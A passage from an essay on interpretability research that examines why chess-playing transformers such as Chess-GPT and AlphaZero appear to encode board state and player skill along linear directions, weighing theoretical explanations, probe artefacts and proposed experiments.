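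When it does vanish, two texts that differ in one yes-or-no concept have final vectors that differ along a fixed direction. Moving a vector along that direction has the same effect as changing the network's estimate of the concept. This explanation suits skill, which affects the moves but is not written in the text. The running total of evidence about a player's weakness is the kind of log-odds that the formula makes linear.

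But the remainder can be large. Suppose half of all players are weak, and a weak player's next character is Q with probability 0.3 and N with probability 0.2, while a strong player's is Q with probability 0.2 and N with probability 0.3. The player is then 60% likely to be weak after a single Q and 40% likely after a single N. The difference between these probabilities, 0.2, is the coefficient in the theorem's linear term.

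| Log-odds of a weak player | Linear term for Q against N | True log-odds of Q against N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

The true log-odds cannot exceed ln 1.5, or 0.41, because even a player who is certainly weak produces Q only 1.5 times as often as N. So the linear term is accurate while the player's strength is uncertain, but inaccurate once the evidence is strong.

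Making single characters weaker evidence, as the conditions require, shrinks both the error and the linear term. With probabilities of 0.26 and 0.24 instead of 0.3 and 0.2, the error in the last row falls from 0.41 to 0.08 and the linear term falls from 0.80 to 0.16, so the error is still about half the linear term.

Neither chess concept meets the condition that the text should almost, but not completely, determine it. One game leaves a player's strength quite uncertain. The moves determine the board exactly, so every other board has probability zero and a log-probability of minus infinity, which no finite vector can match. The table suggests that uncertainty is the lesser problem, so the formula may describe skill fairly well even though skill breaks one of its conditions.

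Chess-GPT also has far too few tokens for the theorem to apply. It has 512 activations, so it would need 513 tokens, but it has only 32. Davis and colleagues' UCI model would need 769 and has 72. Chess-GPT's characters still provide 31 of the equations, which constrain the part of the final vector that affects the prediction of the next character. They don't constrain the rest of the vector, where most of the board information would have to fit. Liu and colleagues also limit their result to the last layer and leave the middle layers as an open problem.

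The paper's experiments on language models tested a consequence of the theorem using 27 yes-or-no concepts, such as gender. They compared the differences between paired activations with the weights of linear classifiers. Each classifier's weights aligned much more with its own concept's difference than with the others. The low alignment with other concepts is weak support, since unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions anyway.

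### Information for later tokens

Linear structure can appear with a vocabulary even smaller than Chess-GPT's. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. The best possible predictor of such a sequence tracks a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

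In one of these processes, two random bits precede a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit does not help predict the second, but a predictor that forgot it could not predict the third. Similarly, a pawn on a2 can have no effect on the next character and still matter ten moves later.

This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues recovered the belief states with a linear regression on the joined activations of all four layers. Distances between the recovered belief states matched the true distances (*R*² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (*R*² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole structure, and the last layer represented it poorly.

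The vocabulary had only two tokens. With 64 activations in each layer, Liu and colleagues' theorem would have needed 65 tokens, so something other than a rich vocabulary must have produced the linear form.

Shai and colleagues point out that in chess, each board determines the distribution of future moves, so boards correspond to belief states. Human players' moves also depend on their skill, so a complete belief state would include the probability of each skill level. A predictor therefore has reason to represent both the board and the players' skill, for the same purpose of predicting moves. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that a network would have to compress the boards, because there are far too many possible boards for each to have its own dimension. It could do this by using a direction for each piece on each square.

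Predicting later tokens does not by itself require a linear representation. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Training nonetheless seems to favour linear solutions.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found similar structure in six ordinary language models. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model, using 40 such processes in four families. Linear regression recovered the belief states with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the families, the activations contained more information about the belief state than the next-token probabilities or their logarithms could explain.

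Overwriting the belief state at the last ten positions moved the models' predictions towards the new belief, while inserting a random one did not. Balcells and colleagues could not establish whether the additional information affects predictions beyond the next token. Information about the a2 pawn would need to have that effect, so this part of the explanation is still a conjecture for chess.

### Layers that begin with weighted sums

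The structure of the network offers a reason for the linear form. Suppose a pawn on c2 adds a fixed vector *d* to the residual stream *h*. A neuron in a later layer begins by multiplying the stream by its input weights *w*:

$$w\cdot(h+d)=w\cdot h+w\cdot d$$

Any later neuron with suitable weights can use the pawn. Apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation, the pawn shifts that neuron's input by the same amount in every position. If no weighted sum could detect the pawn, each layer that needed it would first have to use some of its neurons to decode it.

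*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also compares the neurons of the next layer to linear probes. Chess-GPT's 25 million parameters are consistent with a standard design that has 2,048 such neurons in each of its eight layers. That is far more than the 31 differences between output scores, and more than the 736 possible facts about which piece is on which square.

On this account, the facts with the clearest directions should be those that many later computations use, whether or not the next character can express them. The opponent's pieces affect nearly every choice of move, and they are almost as easy to read as the player's own, as the account predicts. Readability should also peak before the layers that use a fact, and it may fade afterwards. Chess-GPT's representation of the board fits this pattern. *Where meaning lives* (2026) reports a similar pattern for properties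 of word meaning in ordinary language models, where a linear probe rarely works best on the final layer. The paper attributes this to the final layers reshaping the information for the output, which makes it harder to read but does not necessarily remove it.

AlphaZero's convolutions also begin with weighted sums, and they use the same weights at every square, which favours one direction for "my knight" across the whole board. But a convolution combines only neighbouring squares, whereas McGrath and colleagues' probes could use all 16,384 activations at once. The weighted sums inside the blocks therefore don't explain why such a probe can read a total for the whole board, such as the difference in material. The value head may explain it, because it must combine information from every square to predict the result.

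Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, turn the idea into a theorem. They call a feature communicable if it takes the same value in several contexts and a linear part of the network can recover it. For the unembedding matrix *W*, this means that there are fixed weights φ for which

$$\phi^{\top}W h(c)=g(f(c))$$

in every context *c*, where *f* is the feature and *g* converts its value into a number. The theorem states that the information about such a feature lies in a subspace that is the same in every context. For a yes-or-no feature, the subspace is a single direction.

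Most of the conclusion follows from the definition. If φ and *W* recover the feature everywhere, then *W*<sup>⊤</sup>φ is a fixed direction that recovers it, the kind of direction a linear probe finds. The theorem does not explain why a network would make the contents of c2 communicable.

Saurez and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing the usual unembedding with a small non-linear network. They also trained a linear probe on the same activations, without letting its training signal affect the transformer. The non-linear head got about 95% of the answers right and the probe about 20%. With some random seeds, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, a known solution to this kind of task, and the probe then succeeded too.

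So a network can solve a task without representing the answer linearly, provided that its output layer doesn't require it. The result also weakens the argument that weighted sums explain linear representations in the middle layers. The non-linear head begins with a weighted sum, as the neurons inside a transformer do, and this did not force the answer into a linear form. Inside Chess-GPT, weighted sums followed by non-linear steps can at most make linear representations more likely. This effect may be stronger there than in the division model, because many neurons in several layers use the same facts about the board, while the division model had only one head.

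Othello-GPT shows that the preference for linear representations is selective. A linear probe can recover whether a disc belongs to the player to move or the opponent, but not whether it is black or white, although the activations contain enough information to determine both. Ownership determines which moves are legal, so it is more useful to the layers that choose a move.

Saurez and colleagues add an argument about capacity. A typical language model has about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, so tokens must share directions, and sharing works best when each direction stands for a reusable feature. Chess-GPT, whose tokens are single characters, has 16 times as many dimensions as tokens, so each character could have its own direction. Any need to share directions would have to come from the hundreds of facts about the board.

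### Whether the probe creates the linearity

A linear probe with 512 inputs can sort almost any 512 examples into two groups, even if the labels are random. Karvonen tested his probes on new games, which rules out this kind of overfitting as an explanation for his results, but does not rule out other artefacts.

Balcells and colleagues demonstrated one such explanation by giving the models sequences with no hidden structure, in which each letter was independent of the others. They then used regression to try to recover the beliefs an observer would hold after seeing the last few letters. The regression succeeded almost perfectly for beliefs based on only the last letter, because a few distinct cases are easy to separate in a large space. It still did surprisingly well for the last 20 letters in three of the four families. Sequences with real hidden structure usually gave better results, and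 only that difference counts as evidence.

Chess probes on random networks benefit from similar traces of the input, but much less when researchers leave out pieces on their starting squares.

The structure of the training data can also produce directions. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analysed a simple linear network that learns about two yes-or-no properties, such as shape and colour. They measured the direction from circle to square separately for red and for blue objects. At the end of training, the cosine similarity of the two directions is

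$$\alpha=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

Here ν<sub>*x*</sub> measures how strongly shape and colour interact in the inputs, relative to the effect of shape alone, and ν<sub>*y*</sub> measures the same for the targets. Values of 0.25 and 0.36 give a similarity of 0.54. If either is zero, the two directions are identical, so inputs in which shape and colour don't interact are enough to align them, whatever the network has to predict. In networks that set negative values to zero, as AlphaZero does, the inputs matter more than the targets.

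AlphaZero's input has a separate plane for each kind of piece, so some of its linear structure may come directly from the input. Less of Chess-GPT's linear structure can come from its input, because no weighted sum of the input characters gives the board.

Another concern is that researchers may choose labels by trial and error. Karvonen took "mine" and "yours" from the Othello work instead of searching for them. For skill, however, he switched to two extreme groups after a regression on ratings gave a less clear result.

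Linear probes do not succeed on everything, but they can succeed even when a network represents a property on a curve. Lee and colleagues give examples of curved representations, such as days of the week on a circle and, in a recurrent network, positions in a sequence on concentric rings. Each of seven points on a circle is the furthest out in its own direction, so a linear probe that picks the highest of seven scores would name every day correctly. This hardly matters for the board, because the kinds of chess piece have no natural order, but it matters more for ratings, which do.

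The sceptical explanation fails for the board, because probes are far more accurate on trained networks than on random ones, and editing activations along the probes' directions makes the model's moves fit the altered board. The evidence that the model represents skill is weaker, since a direction that tracks material or unusual positions could explain part of both the probe's accuracy and the effect of steering.

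### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Liu and colleagues' argument also predicts that a large share of the skill direction in the last layer lies in the 31 dimensions that affect Chess-GPT's next character, so measuring this share for each direction would test their argument too. If the later layers' weighted sums explain the board directions, those directions need not have a large share in the 31 dimensions, but the neurons that follow should have larger weights along them than along random directions. Ideally, both tests would use differences between average activations as well as probe weights.

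Another test is to retrain Chess-GPT with a small non-linear network in place of the unembedding. The 8-layer model takes little enough compute to train several times, and the division experiment shows that one run would not be enough. If the softmax and unembedding cause the linear structure, the probes should get worse, especially near the output. If the weighted sums in later layers cause it, the board should stay readable in the middle layers, since those sums would still be there. To test the effect of the sums directly, researchers would have to change how the internal layers take in the residual stream, for example by passing it through a non-linear step first.

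Ratings allow a more exact test. Suppose the model's belief about a player's rating is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its log-odds for 2050 against 1550 are then

$$\ln\frac{p(2050\mid x)}{p(1550\mid x)}=\frac{500\,(\mu-1800)}{\sigma^2}$$

With μ at 2000, this is 2.5 if σ is 200 and 10 if σ is 100. If the activations follow log-probabilities, as in Liu and colleagues' formula, the score along the skill direction should rise linearly with the estimated rating, and more steeply as the game goes on and the estimate becomes more certain. If the model stores only its best estimate of the rating, the slope should stay the same. The ratings in Davis and colleagues' training games cover a wide enough range to tell a line from a curve.

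Researchers could use the same games to test whether the skill probe depends on openings. They would train it only on games that begin 1.e4 and test it on games that begin 1.d4. If the probe mostly recognises openings, its accuracy should fall towards that of a random network.
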